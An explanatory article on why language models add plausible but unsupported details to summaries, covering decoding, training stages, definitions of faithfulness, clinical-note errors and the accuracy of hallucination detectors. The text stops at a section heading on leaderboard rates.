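# Why language models add plausible unstated details when they summarize

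## How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Companies train these models on very large collections of writing, and people use them to summarize documents such as emails, meeting notes and court filings. The summaries usually read well, but some contain details that the original text never gave, most of which sound right.

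Take an invented note about a boiler:

> Dana emailed the landlord on Monday. The boiler had failed for the third time since she moved in, and she had attached the two earlier invoices. He wrote back the same evening and said someone would come on Thursday.

A model asked to put this into one sentence might write:

> Left without heating, Dana complained to her landlord, who will send an engineer on Thursday.

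Most of that sentence has a clear basis in the note, but "without heating" and "an engineer" do not. The boiler may heat only the water, or Dana may own an electric heater. The landlord promised "someone", who might be a handyman rather than an engineer. Both phrases are additions, meaning details that the source (the text being summarized) neither states nor entails. Both may well be true, but a reader who sees only the summary cannot distinguish them from details the note does give, such as "Thursday".

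### One token at a time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. When the task is a summary, that text consists of the instruction, the source and whatever part of the summary already exists, so each step produces the distribution

p(next token | source, summary so far)

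where the bar means "given". The software then picks one token. It may always take the most probable one, which is greedy decoding, or make a random draw weighted by the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again, until the pick is a special token that ends the output. With x for the source and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the summary, the probability of the whole summary is the product of the steps:

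p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the summary has reached "who will send". Illustrative probabilities for the next token might be 0.35 for "someone", 0.30 for "an", 0.25 for "a" and 0.10 for everything else. Only "someone" repeats the note. If the model picks "an", it does not go back to reconsider that choice. The sentence then needs a word that begins with a vowel sound and names a person who visits broken boilers, so "engineer" might have a probability of 0.85. The probability of "an engineer" is therefore 0.30 × 0.85, or about 0.26.

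Greedy decoding would have avoided that addition, since "someone" was the most likely token. It might not have avoided the other one. Suppose the probabilities after "Left without" were 0.50 for "heating", 0.20 for "hot" (starting "hot water"), 0.10 for "a" (starting "a working boiler") and 0.20 for all other tokens. Greedy decoding would then choose "heating", which the source doesn't support, so a model can add unstated details even without random sampling.

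Nothing in this loop records whether a token came from the source or from memory. "Thursday" and "engineer" come from the same list of probabilities. The note makes "Thursday" more likely, and what the model learned in training about who repairs boilers makes "engineer" more likely, but the list holds only one probability per token.

An older design did have something like that column. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, built a summarizer called the pointer-generator network, with an explicit switch between copying a word and generating one. At each step it computed a number g between 0 and 1 and mixed two distributions:

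P(w) = g × V(w) + (1 − g) × C(w)

V(w) is the probability of the word w in the model's general vocabulary. C(w) is the network's total attention at that step to the places in the source where w occurs. The boiler note does not contain "engineer", so C is zero and all of that word's probability comes from V. For "Thursday", if g is 0.2, V is 0.01 and C is 0.9, copying contributes 0.72 of the total probability of 0.722.

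Even this switch separates words by whether they were copied, not by whether the source supports them. See and colleagues give the example of a summary that says Germany "beat" Argentina when the source has only "victorious" and "win". The word is new, but the claim is faithful, meaning the source supports it. A plain language model of the kind used today has no g. It copies often and accurately, but the copying happens inside the network.

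A model's internal state keeps some trace of a token's origin. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four open models a one-sentence document and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" The models answered "Paris" both when the document gave that fact and when it was about the capital of Canada. When asked afterwards where the answer came from, they named the document in the first case and their own knowledge in the second. The researchers then copied the stored internal state for the question and answer from one kind of run into the other, without changing the text. In all the runs that qualified for the test, the model's report switched to match the copied state.

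In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best classifier distinguished between answers read from the prompt and answers recalled from training with an F1 score of up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. To make each answer's origin clear, they made only one of the two sources available each time.

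A word in a summary seldom has a single source. The boiler, the landlord and the Thursday visit in the note all make "engineer" more likely, and so does what the model learned elsewhere about repairs. Attribution methods try to trace a model's output back to passages in its input, but they do badly when these two influences overlap. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a 2026 benchmark study designed to test this, reports that every method it tested was near chance at separating the two. A user who has only the finished summary has less information than these researchers did.

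### Copying, rewording and merging

See and colleagues describe two broad ways to shorten a text. An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the source. An abstractive summary may use words and phrases that are not in the source, as a person's summary normally does. Language models write abstractive summaries unless someone tells them otherwise.

An extractive summary of the boiler note could keep only its last sentence: "He wrote back the same evening and said someone would come on Thursday." This summary adds no unstated details, but it is nearly useless because the reader can't tell who wrote back or why anyone is coming. In *Cut and Paste Based Text Summarization* (2000), Jing and McKeown made the same complaint about the summarizers of their day, whose extracted sentences could be incoherent or even misleading when put together.

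To find out how people summarize, Jing and McKeown compared 30 articles with summaries by professional writers. The writers mostly reused the article's text and edited it by cutting phrases, merging sentences, rearranging the grammar, paraphrasing, changing the order, and replacing descriptions with more general or more specific ones. In one summary, "the White House's top drug official" became "Gen. Barry R. McCaffrey, the White House's top drug official". Jing and McKeown's program added names this way only if the full name appeared elsewhere in the article, but a person or a language model can make the same edit from memory. Turning "someone" into "an engineer" is an edit of this type that nothing in the note supports. In a set of 300 human-written abstracts, the two researchers also found that 19 percent of sentences had been written from scratch.

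Merging carries a risk of its own. Deleting a clause from one sentence usually leaves something true, whereas joining two sentences means stating how their contents relate. Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, had crowd workers judge news-summary sentences that five systems of the time had made by merging material from two source sentences. On average 61.7 percent of them were faithful to the article. The way of merging mattered a great deal:

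| How the sentence combined its two sources | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Two pieces of similar length, joined end to end | 83% |
| A long piece joined to a short one | 69% |
| A description of a person or thing swapped for another | 53% |
| Anything more complex | 25% |

The judges often disagreed, and they passed only 88 percent of the human-written sentences, so the levels are rough. The systems are also long out of date. The order still makes sense, because joining pieces end to end leaves the source's wording intact, while more complex merges need new wording to express how the pieces connect.

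Merging can also cause errors without adding outside material. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) quotes a system's summary of a text about a woman who was born on March 5, 1898, and died soon after her 117th birthday. The summary gave March 5, 1898, as the date the world's oldest person died, attaching a date from the source to the wrong event. The boiler summary fails differently. It combines the broken boiler, the email and the promised visit into one sentence, which needs an opening phrase to describe Dana's state. The note describes only the boiler's state and leaves the reader to infer Dana's.

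Durmus and colleagues also measured rewording more generally, by the share of three-word sequences in a summary that do not occur in its source. They trained the same kinds of system on two news collections, one with human summaries that stay close to the article's wording and one with single-sentence summaries in largely new words. Annotators judged the strongest system's output faithful 95 percent of the time on the first collection and 61 percent on the second. Unfaithful sentences tended to contradict the article in the first collection and to add information absent from it in the second. However, the human summaries in each collection also taught the system what a summary may contain, so rewording cannot explain the whole 34-point gap. A review of earlier studies in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) also notes that summaries with more new wording tend to be less faithful across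 a range of models, though this does not settle how much rewording itself contributes.

*Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific abstracts and found that human researchers consistently introduced more new wording than any of the language models tested. Heavy paraphrase alone is therefore a weak explanation for what current models add. The boiler summary, for example, went beyond its source with only a few new words.

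### How the model was trained

The loop of prediction and picking is the same for every language model. Training sets the probabilities, and it proceeds in stages.

A language model that writes summaries starts as a base model, which learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Training adjusts the network to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token that actually came next. This penalty is large when the network confidently predicts a different token and almost zero when it confidently predicts the right one. The resulting model continues texts and does not reliably answer requests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that follows a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is how quizzes go in its training data. Given the boiler note alone, a base model might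 continue with what happened on Thursday. To get a summary, a user has to set up a text in which a summary plausibly comes next, for instance by adding "Summary:" after the note.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers, generally with the same kind of loss. For summaries, each pair is a source and an example summary. The loss measures how closely the model's prediction matches the example, not whether the source supports the example. If an example had "an engineer" where its source had "someone", training would make "engineer" more probable.

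Developers next tune the model on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two or more outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give outputs scores that predict those choices. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that SFT produced. Each score applies to the whole summary and doesn't identify which phrases raised or lowered it. Some developers instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less computation because it learns from the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

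The latest training stage to become common is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program replaces the reward model and checks the outcome, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) contrasts this with RLHF, which relies on learned human preferences for qualities that no simple rule can check. Most of the qualities that make a summary good are of this kind.

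This stage is behind the models that "think", writing out a long stretch of reasoning before the answer. When such a model summarizes, its own reasoning joins the text on which each prediction depends:

p(next token | source, reasoning, summary so far)

Reasoning before writing the summary could help if the model uses it to review what the note contains. But it could also hurt if the reasoning includes the line "so she has no heating", because that phrase is then in the model's context, almost as if it had come from the note.

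The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole training sequence for one family of models, including the data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion more chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning follow. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the base stages took about 47 days of computing and the later ones about 9. The developers deliberately included instructions with answers and examples of written-out reasoning in the 100 billion tokens. A recent "base model" has therefore already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, which makes it harder to compare base models with the assistants made from them.

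Developers keep making small changes to how they train models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek first trains specialist models for separate domains, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It then uses on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own outputs and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for them. The model being trained could pick up the teacher's summarizing habits this way, including the habit of adding unstated details. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a later release kept the same training methods, and essentially all of its improvement came from better training data and tasks.

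Most leading companies disclose much less. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic describes pretraining on a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning", and mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection". Outsiders can't tell from this which stage taught the model to write "an engineer". Evidence about individual stages has to come mainly from open models or from experiments that developers choose to publish.

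### Candidate causes

Several explanations could account for the boiler summary. The model may have learned to go a little beyond the text from example summaries that said more than their sources. Prior knowledge, meaning what the model learned in training and can produce without the source, may have outweighed the note, since failed boilers go with cold flats and engineers repair boilers. The model may have been gap-filling, which means supplying a likely detail where the summary needs one that the note leaves out, such as why Dana wrote or who is coming. Or training on human preferences (RLHF) may have rewarded text that reads as fluent and complete, and "an engineer" reads as more complete than "someone". These causes can act together on a single word. RLHF could encourage or discourage added detail, since the people who compare summaries may like it or may notice that it is unsupported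 and mark it down.

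## What counts as an unstated detail

Identifying additions in a summary requires an exact test of when a text supports a claim. Researchers have proposed several tests that classify some phrases differently, so the number of additions a model appears to make depends on the test.

### Testing for support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes testing a claim by putting "according to the source" in front of it and asking whether a generic reader would agree with the result. "According to the note, Dana emailed the landlord on Monday" passes this test, but "According to the note, an engineer will come on Thursday" does not.

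A claim must make sense on its own before anyone can test it. To test "He wrote back the same evening," a reader must first replace "he" with "the landlord" and "the same evening" with "Monday evening." Rashkin and colleagues call the rewritten sentence an explicature, a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but doesn't depend on the surrounding text. They told annotators to apply the test strictly, without further assumptions, and to fail a whole summary if any part of it failed.

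Even a strict reader brings some knowledge to the test. Suppose a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album as November 1968. It supports the claim that he was 25 at the time, but only for a reader who does the subtraction. In another example, the passage gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader also has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

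Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, handle this by including outside knowledge in the definitions. In the table below, D is the source, E is knowledge of the world, s is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ means "entails". D also includes knowledge of the language, including how people ordinarily use it.

| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | D ⊨ s, and everything in s has an equivalent in D |
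| Implicitly supported | D ⊨ s, but something in s has no direct equivalent in D |
| Out-dependent | D alone does not entail s, but D and E together do |
| Fabricated | D and E together do not entail s, and D does not contradict it |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ not-s |

Their example of an out-dependent sentence comes from an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who "collected his sixth" green jacket in 1986. In a model's summary, this became six wins at the Masters Tournament. Readers who follow golf will recognize the paraphrase, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but other readers have to look it up.

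### Four cases in the boiler summary

These labels ignore probability. "An engineer" comes out as fabricated, and so would "an astronaut". Most additions sound right, so it helps to divide the claims that a source does not entail into two groups. A claim is strongly implied if almost any reader would draw it from the source, even though the source could be true and the claim false. It is merely plausible if it fits the source but several alternatives fit about as well. With stated and entailed claims, that makes four cases:

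| Phrase in the summary | What the note gives | Case |
|---|---|---|
| "on Thursday" | "on Thursday" | Stated |
| "her landlord" | "the landlord", and the fact that Dana moved in | Entailed |
| "complained" | An email, a third failure, two invoices | Entailed or strongly implied |
| "without heating" | A failed boiler | Strongly implied |
| "an engineer" | "someone" | Merely plausible |

Readers of English take "the landlord" to mean the landlord of the person whose home the text is about, much as they take "she" to mean Dana. Nothing in the note suggests that Dana is lodging with a friend who is the real tenant, although that is possible.

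"Complained" is harder to classify because the note doesn't give the wording of the email. The word follows from the note if any report of a third breakdown counts as a complaint, but if complaining requires annoyance, the reader has to infer that the sender was annoyed.

The note doesn't rule out that the boiler heats only the water, though that would surprise most readers. "Without heating" is therefore an added detail, but it has better support than "an engineer".

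People accept many strongly implied claims, which researchers working on dialogue summaries call circumstantial inferences. In *Entailed Between the Lines*, Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025) call a conclusion an "implied entailment" if it takes an extra mental step, such as applying world knowledge or conversational conventions. They built a collection of 10,000 short passages and 40,000 claims about them. In one passage, Diane asks Sophie if she would like to go to a party, and Sophie says she is too tired. The claim that Sophie would prefer not to go is an implied entailment.

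To check the labels, the six researchers annotated 200 passage-and-claim pairs, with three people judging each one. The majority agreed with the label for 94 percent of the implied entailments and 96 percent of the explicit ones. This is good evidence that people can agree on what a text implies. But the judges were specialists, there were only about 50 implied cases, and a language model had written the claims to be clear examples.

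The category is also looser than strict entailment, since Sophie may badly want to go to the party and still be too tired. In another passage, a colleague asks Alicia to hang out after work, and she replies that she "could do with a stiff drink". Havaldar and colleagues say the passage implies that Alicia hopes to spend time with the colleague, but not that she would benefit from a night out. Other readers might well disagree, and the researchers acknowledge that implications vary with culture and personal background.

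Models that judge entailment have tended to be stricter than people. Havaldar and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four standard entailment datasets. Depending on the training set, it recognized 91 to 98 percent of the explicit entailments in their new dataset but only 50 to 71 percent of the implied ones. A detector trained on such datasets will tend to flag details that most readers would accept.

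### Faithful and factual

The older and more widely used distinction is based on where an error comes from. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) illustrates it with summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called the rival candidate, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". This is an intrinsic hallucination, because Khan, London and the office of mayor all appear in the article but the system combined them wrongly. Another system called Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith". This is an extrinsic hallucination, the research term for an addition, because no Nigel appears in the article.

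Two of the summaries, one by a fine-tuned GPT model and the other by the BBC's own journalist, also gave the year of the election as 2016. The article never gives the year, so "2016" is extrinsic in the same way as "Nigel". The election did take place in 2016, so the detail is factual, meaning true of the world, without being faithful. This is a hard case partly because the article mentions that the sitting mayor would step down "next year", and a reader who knew that it appeared in 2015 could work out the year. Whether the source supports "2016" therefore depends on whether the publication date counts as part of the source.

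A detail can also be faithful without being factual. If the landlord forgets and nobody comes until Friday, "Thursday" still matches the note. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a passage claims that water has a smell and the summary calls water odorless. The summary is correct about water but contradicts its source, so an intrinsic hallucination can also be true.

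Studies define these terms differently. Maynez and colleagues count "2016" as extrinsic even though it is correct, whereas Bao and colleagues use "extrinsic" only for unsupported details that are also untrue. The two studies' rates of extrinsic hallucination therefore measure different things.

### When a paraphrase says too much

In *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (EACL student workshop, 2026), Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi found that the two older categories missed a common problem. They added a third label, paraphrase error, for rewording that shifts the meaning without clearly inventing or contradicting anything. In one article, someone "suggested" that Pakistan might lose preferential treatment from the United States. The summary turned this into a warning that the treatment might be revoked. Replacing "emailed" with "complained" is a similar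 change.

Six annotators labeled 1,938 sentences from summaries that three older models wrote of Japanese BBC articles. The counts below are of labels, and one sentence could have more than one.

| Model | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Paraphrase error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 21 | 30 |
| Swallow (8 billion parameters) | 68 | 17 | 11 |
| LLM-jp (13 billion parameters) | 40 | 25 | 3 |

GPT-4o reused far fewer of the source's two-word sequences than the other models, so it had more chances to change the meaning. The counts do not measure how often the models err in normal use, because Tanaka and colleagues chose articles for which at least one summary looked faulty.

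The new label did not settle every case. One article reported the first launch of Americans into space from American soil in nine years. A summary left out "from American soil", which made it the first time in nine years that Americans had gone into space at all. The annotators split among all four available labels, including "faithful", because none covers a claim that becomes too broad for the source to support when a summary drops a qualification.

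In another case, a summary replaced the Chinese social network Weibo with WeChat. Annotators who know these are separate services may treat the change as new information, while others may see it as a clumsy paraphrase. Agreement was modest overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it was 0.39 for whether a sentence was faithful, and 0.51 on a separate set of summaries where annotators could see one another's labels and reconsider.

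### Whether a true addition is an error

Maynez and colleagues accept additions such as "2016" if they are true and make the summary better. They note that people summarize in their own words, for a particular audience, and draw on what they already know. A good sports report, for instance, reflects an understanding of the game. On this view, a correct detail improves a summary if it helps the reader understand the events. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of an article that refers only to "Mr Juncker". The summary introduces him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which helps anyone who has forgotten who he was.

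One argument for a stricter rule is that a summary stands in for its source. Readers will assume that the article contained each detail and may cite the article for it, so even a true addition misinforms them about the article. A stricter rule can also be easier to apply, because checking support requires only the summary and the article, whereas checking truth may require searching other sources. Rashkin and colleagues exclude truth from their test for support and leave it to separate measures.

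*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces such disagreements to different choices of reference. An evaluator has to decide what counts as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims are hallucinations. If the article is the only source, "2016" is unknown, but if public records also count, it is true. This explains how two careful evaluators can disagree, but it is less useful for counting additions, because "an engineer" would also be unknown and so would not be counted.

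The permissive view depends heavily on how often additions are true. Cao and colleagues examined names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 news summaries by the model BART. Of the 862 details that the article neither contained nor supported, 441 were true and 421 were not. Maynez and colleagues had found that more than 90 percent of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, but they judged each summary as a whole and required all three annotators to call it factual, so a correct "2016" would get no credit if the candidate's name was wrong. Even by Cao and colleagues' count, an added name or number in the BART summaries had only about an even chance of being true.

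The permissive view works fairly well for news. Anyone can check Juncker's title or the year of a past election, and neither will change. Another source mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary calls it the 2014 Man Booker Prize. The *FaithBench* annotators all passed this, although Ding and colleagues later reclassified it as out-dependent. A riskier summary in the same collection describes a July 2013 factory explosion as the "last" one there. The article reports the explosion but doesn't show that it was the last, and a model's memory may be out of date.

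The choice of rule also affects models' rankings and measured error rates. Bao and colleagues label an addition "benign" when world knowledge or common sense supports it and readers would welcome it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only clearly unwanted hallucinations counted against it, but joint seventh when questionable and benign ones did too. In the study by Ding and colleagues, 6 percent of GPT-5's sentences were marked as unfaithful and another 16 percent fell into the unclear categories, mainly out-dependent, so a strict evaluator could report a rate more than three times as high as a lenient one. Both studies used passages chosen to be difficult, so the gaps may differ in size on ordinary documents.

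The permissive view is much harder to defend for medical notes. *One note in three* (2026) counts the errors made by three AI scribes, products that turn a consultation into a written note. When a patient's first name was inaudible in one recording, the scribe supplied a name and used it throughout the note. In another case, "yesterday" became a specific calendar date. A third note reported examination findings from a telephone consultation in which nobody examined the patient. No public record can confirm details like these, and a doctor who later relies on the note has no reason to doubt them.

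A rule that rejects every unstated detail has its own problems in medicine. Clinical notes usually follow the SOAP format, which covers the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the doctor's assessment and the plan. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that writing these notes requires interpretation and that literal checking penalizes good ones. They had one language model write notes for 100 anonymized consultations and another judge them.

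When the judge had to flag every claim not directly stated in the conversation, the average hallucination rate was 35.2 percent. The researchers then told the judge to accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably make, and gave it access to a database of medical terms. The rate fell to 9.1 percent, close to the 10.4 percent that human annotators found.

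That 26-point fall reflects more than clinical inference. Under the first set of rules, the judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. The strict definitions of support described earlier would allow the first claim, and a drug reference confirms the second. Other rejected claims were real inferences, such as a diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease, which the doctor never named. The patient had burning stomach pain and took ibuprofen daily, and the doctor ordered a test for ulcer-causing bacteria. The judge and the humans may also have rejected different claims, even though their averages were similar.

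Some of what the revised rules allow is open to dispute. The judge accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist if the symptoms persisted, on the grounds that this is standard care, even though the doctor had not mentioned a referral. The plan may be sound medical advice, but the note wrongly attributes it to the doctor. Whether including it is an error depends on whether the note is meant to give medical advice or to record the consultation.

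The paper's sample note also contains details that a clinician could not infer from the conversation. It gives the patient's age as 54 and his smoking history as 15 pack-years (one pack-year is a pack a day for a year). In the conversation, he doesn't mention his age and says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so "15 pack-years" is correct only if he averaged a pack a day. Either figure might have come from the chart that the doctor consults during the visit.

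## How unsupported details are detected and how often they are found

A person can check a summary by comparing each claim with the source. This takes minutes for a short article and much longer for a hospital record, so most published error rates come from detectors, which are automatic methods for checking whether the source supports a summary. Detectors also make mistakes, so these rates reflect both the summarizer's errors and the detector's.

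### Counting shared words

For many years researchers scored summaries mainly with ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary (one that a person wrote for the same source). Suppose a person summarized the boiler note as follows:

> Her landlord will send someone on Thursday to look at the boiler.

The simplest version of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in the two summaries. Here are two invented model summaries with their illustrative scores:

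| Model's summary | Words | Shared with the reference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her landlord will send an engineer on Thursday to look at the boiler. | 13 | 11 | 0.88 |
| Someone is coming on Thursday about the broken boiler. | 9 | 5 | 0.48 |

The first summary scores almost twice as high as the second, even though only the first contains an addition. ROUGE counts "engineer" as an unmatched word, no worse than "coming". It doesn't use the source, so if the person had also written "an engineer", the first summary would have scored a perfect 1. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, warns that such scores may be insufficient because they measure surface similarity and can miss a change in clinical meaning.

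Counting the words that a summary shares with the source would not reliably detect unsupported details. It would flag "engineer" as new, but also "broken", which is a fair paraphrase. It would also miss the error in "The landlord emailed Dana on Monday", which uses only words from the note but gets the sender wrong.

### Scoring claims for entailment

A better test is whether the source entails the summary. Entailment detectors rely on a natural language inference model, a classifier that takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second. Such models traditionally learn from pairs of short texts, so many detectors break the job into pieces:

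1. Split the summary into separate claims and the source into passages.
2. Score every claim against every passage.
3. Keep each claim's highest score, since one supporting passage is enough.
4. Combine the claims' scores into one score for the summary, and compare it with a threshold.

If e(p, c) is the estimated probability that passage p entails claim c, the third step is

score(c) = max over p of e(p, c)

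and the fourth usually takes either the mean or the minimum of these scores.

For the boiler summary, let the first passage be the two sentences about Dana's email and the second be the sentence about the landlord's reply. The scores are illustrative:

| Claim | First passage | Second passage | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana complained to her landlord | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Dana was without heating | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
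| The landlord will send an engineer | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| The visit will be on Thursday | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the summary passes if it is judged by the mean of the best scores, which is 0.63, but fails if it is judged by their minimum, which is 0.20.

Averaging the scores can hide unsupported claims among supported ones. Adding three more claims that each score 0.95 would raise the mean to 0.77, even though both unsupported details would still be in the summary. If the minimum is used instead, a single mistaken low score fails the whole summary, so long summaries fail more often than short ones. The threshold also matters, because "an engineer" would pass at 0.4. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* asks researchers to report how they combined their scores and set their thresholds.

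The illustrative scores also rank the two additions differently from most readers, who would find "without heating" the safer guess. A detector might rate "an engineer" as better supported because that claim closely matches a sentence in the note, with one word made more specific, while no sentence in the note resembles "without heating".

Scoring a claim by its best single passage can also produce false alarms. "The landlord replied on Monday" follows from the note, but only if the reader combines "Monday" in the first passage with "the same evening" in the second. Neither passage supports the claim by itself, so it would get a low score.

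*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes how several well-known detectors vary this procedure. SummaC compares individual sentences of the source with those of the summary. AlignScore uses larger chunks of the source and is trained on several tasks that involve comparing the meanings of two texts. Training examples were in short supply because human labels are expensive, so MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 write examples of unsupported claims to train it on.

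The most widely reported rates come from the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), made by Vectara, a company that sells systems for answering questions from documents. HHEM gives a summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, is a small model with 110 million parameters, and Vectara keeps most details of its training confidential.

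All these detectors are only as lenient as their training examples, which causes false alarms especially with summaries of dialogue.

### Turning the summary into questions

Another family of detectors uses question answering. FEQA, the metric that Durmus and colleagues introduced in 2020, picks out a name or noun phrase in the summary and generates a question to which that phrase is the answer. A second model then answers the question from the source alone, and FEQA compares the two answers. For the boiler summary, the process might go like this:

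| Phrase in the summary | Question | Answer from the note |
|---|---|---|
| "an engineer" | Who will the landlord send on Thursday? | "someone" |
| "Thursday" | When will the landlord send an engineer? | "Thursday" |

The answers in the first row differ, which reveals the addition. The second question contains the same addition, but its answers match, so the phrase passes the check. No question here tests "complained", because it is a verb.

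FEQA compares answers by the words they share, so "the landlord" and "he" count as a complete mismatch even when they refer to the same person. QAFactEval, which Fabbri and colleagues published in 2022, uses a trained model to compare the answers' meanings and also checks whether the source can answer the question at all. Both metrics can point to a particular phrase, but they chain several models together, so a badly worded question or a wrong answer at any stage can spoil the result.

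### Language models as judges

The newest approach is to give a large language model the source and the summary and ask it to judge whether the source supports the summary. The model needs no special training, and the instructions can define exactly what counts as support. Some systems have the model check a list of separate claims, while others have it assess the whole summary at once. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard combines the verdicts of three judge models from different companies, in case a model favors its own output.

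Tamber and colleagues designed FaithJudge, a judge that also uses human annotations. When it assesses a summary, its prompt includes other models' summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the unsupported phrases, noted the relevant parts of the source and labeled each problem. If an annotator had already marked "a plumber" as unsupported in another summary of the boiler note, the judge would be better able to recognize that "an engineer" is unsupported too. However, people must first annotate several summaries of every article in the test.

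### How reliable the detectors are

FaithBench, in which experts labeled some additions "benign", was built to test detectors as well as summarizers. Bao and colleagues collected 750 summaries that ten models from eight families wrote of 75 articles. They chose the articles from Vectara's leaderboard whose summaries five detectors disagreed about most. On this collection, even the best detectors were close to 50 percent accurate, about what guessing would achieve.

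That figure is low largely because of how the researchers chose the articles. When five detectors split three to two over a summary, either two or three of them are wrong, so their average accuracy on that summary is 60 or 40 percent. The selection also left out most of the obvious errors, which detectors catch reliably. FaithBench therefore measures performance on hard cases, and a detector should do better on an ordinary mix of summaries.

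Tamber and colleagues tested many of the same methods on FaithBench and three other collections. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the unfaithful summaries that the detector flags and the faithful ones that it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent. These are the results when each method assessed whole summaries:

| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
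|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore (large) | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 82.1% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 68.8% |

The two judges had different prompts, so the last two rows reflect the prompts as well as the models. No method is reliable on every benchmark. AlignScore does reasonably well on AggreFact, whose summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, but is barely better than guessing on RAGTruth, whose summaries come from later models such as GPT-4. Splitting summaries into claims raised HHEM's score on FaithBench from 52.6 to 66.7 percent but lowered it on AggreFact from 76.6 to 73.2 percent.

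FaithJudge did much better on FaithBench, reaching 84.0 percent with o3-mini as the judge. For each summary, it saw the annotated versions of the other nine summaries of the same article. Its verdicts compare with the human labels as follows:

| Human label | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent with the article | 27 | 176 |

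FaithJudge caught 81 percent of the unwanted hallucinations and passed 87 percent of the consistent summaries, for an average of 84 percent. That average leaves out the questionable and benign cases, and FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries labeled benign. The 84 percent score is therefore a poor guide to how well FaithJudge finds additions that happen to be true.

Perfect agreement with the labels may not be possible, because the FaithBench annotators often disagreed about the benign and questionable cases, and Tamber and colleagues noticed that some labels were wrong. GPT-4o and o3-mini are also old models. Larger judges generally did better in these tests, so a current model may well score higher as a judge.

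### Rates on Vectara's leaderboard

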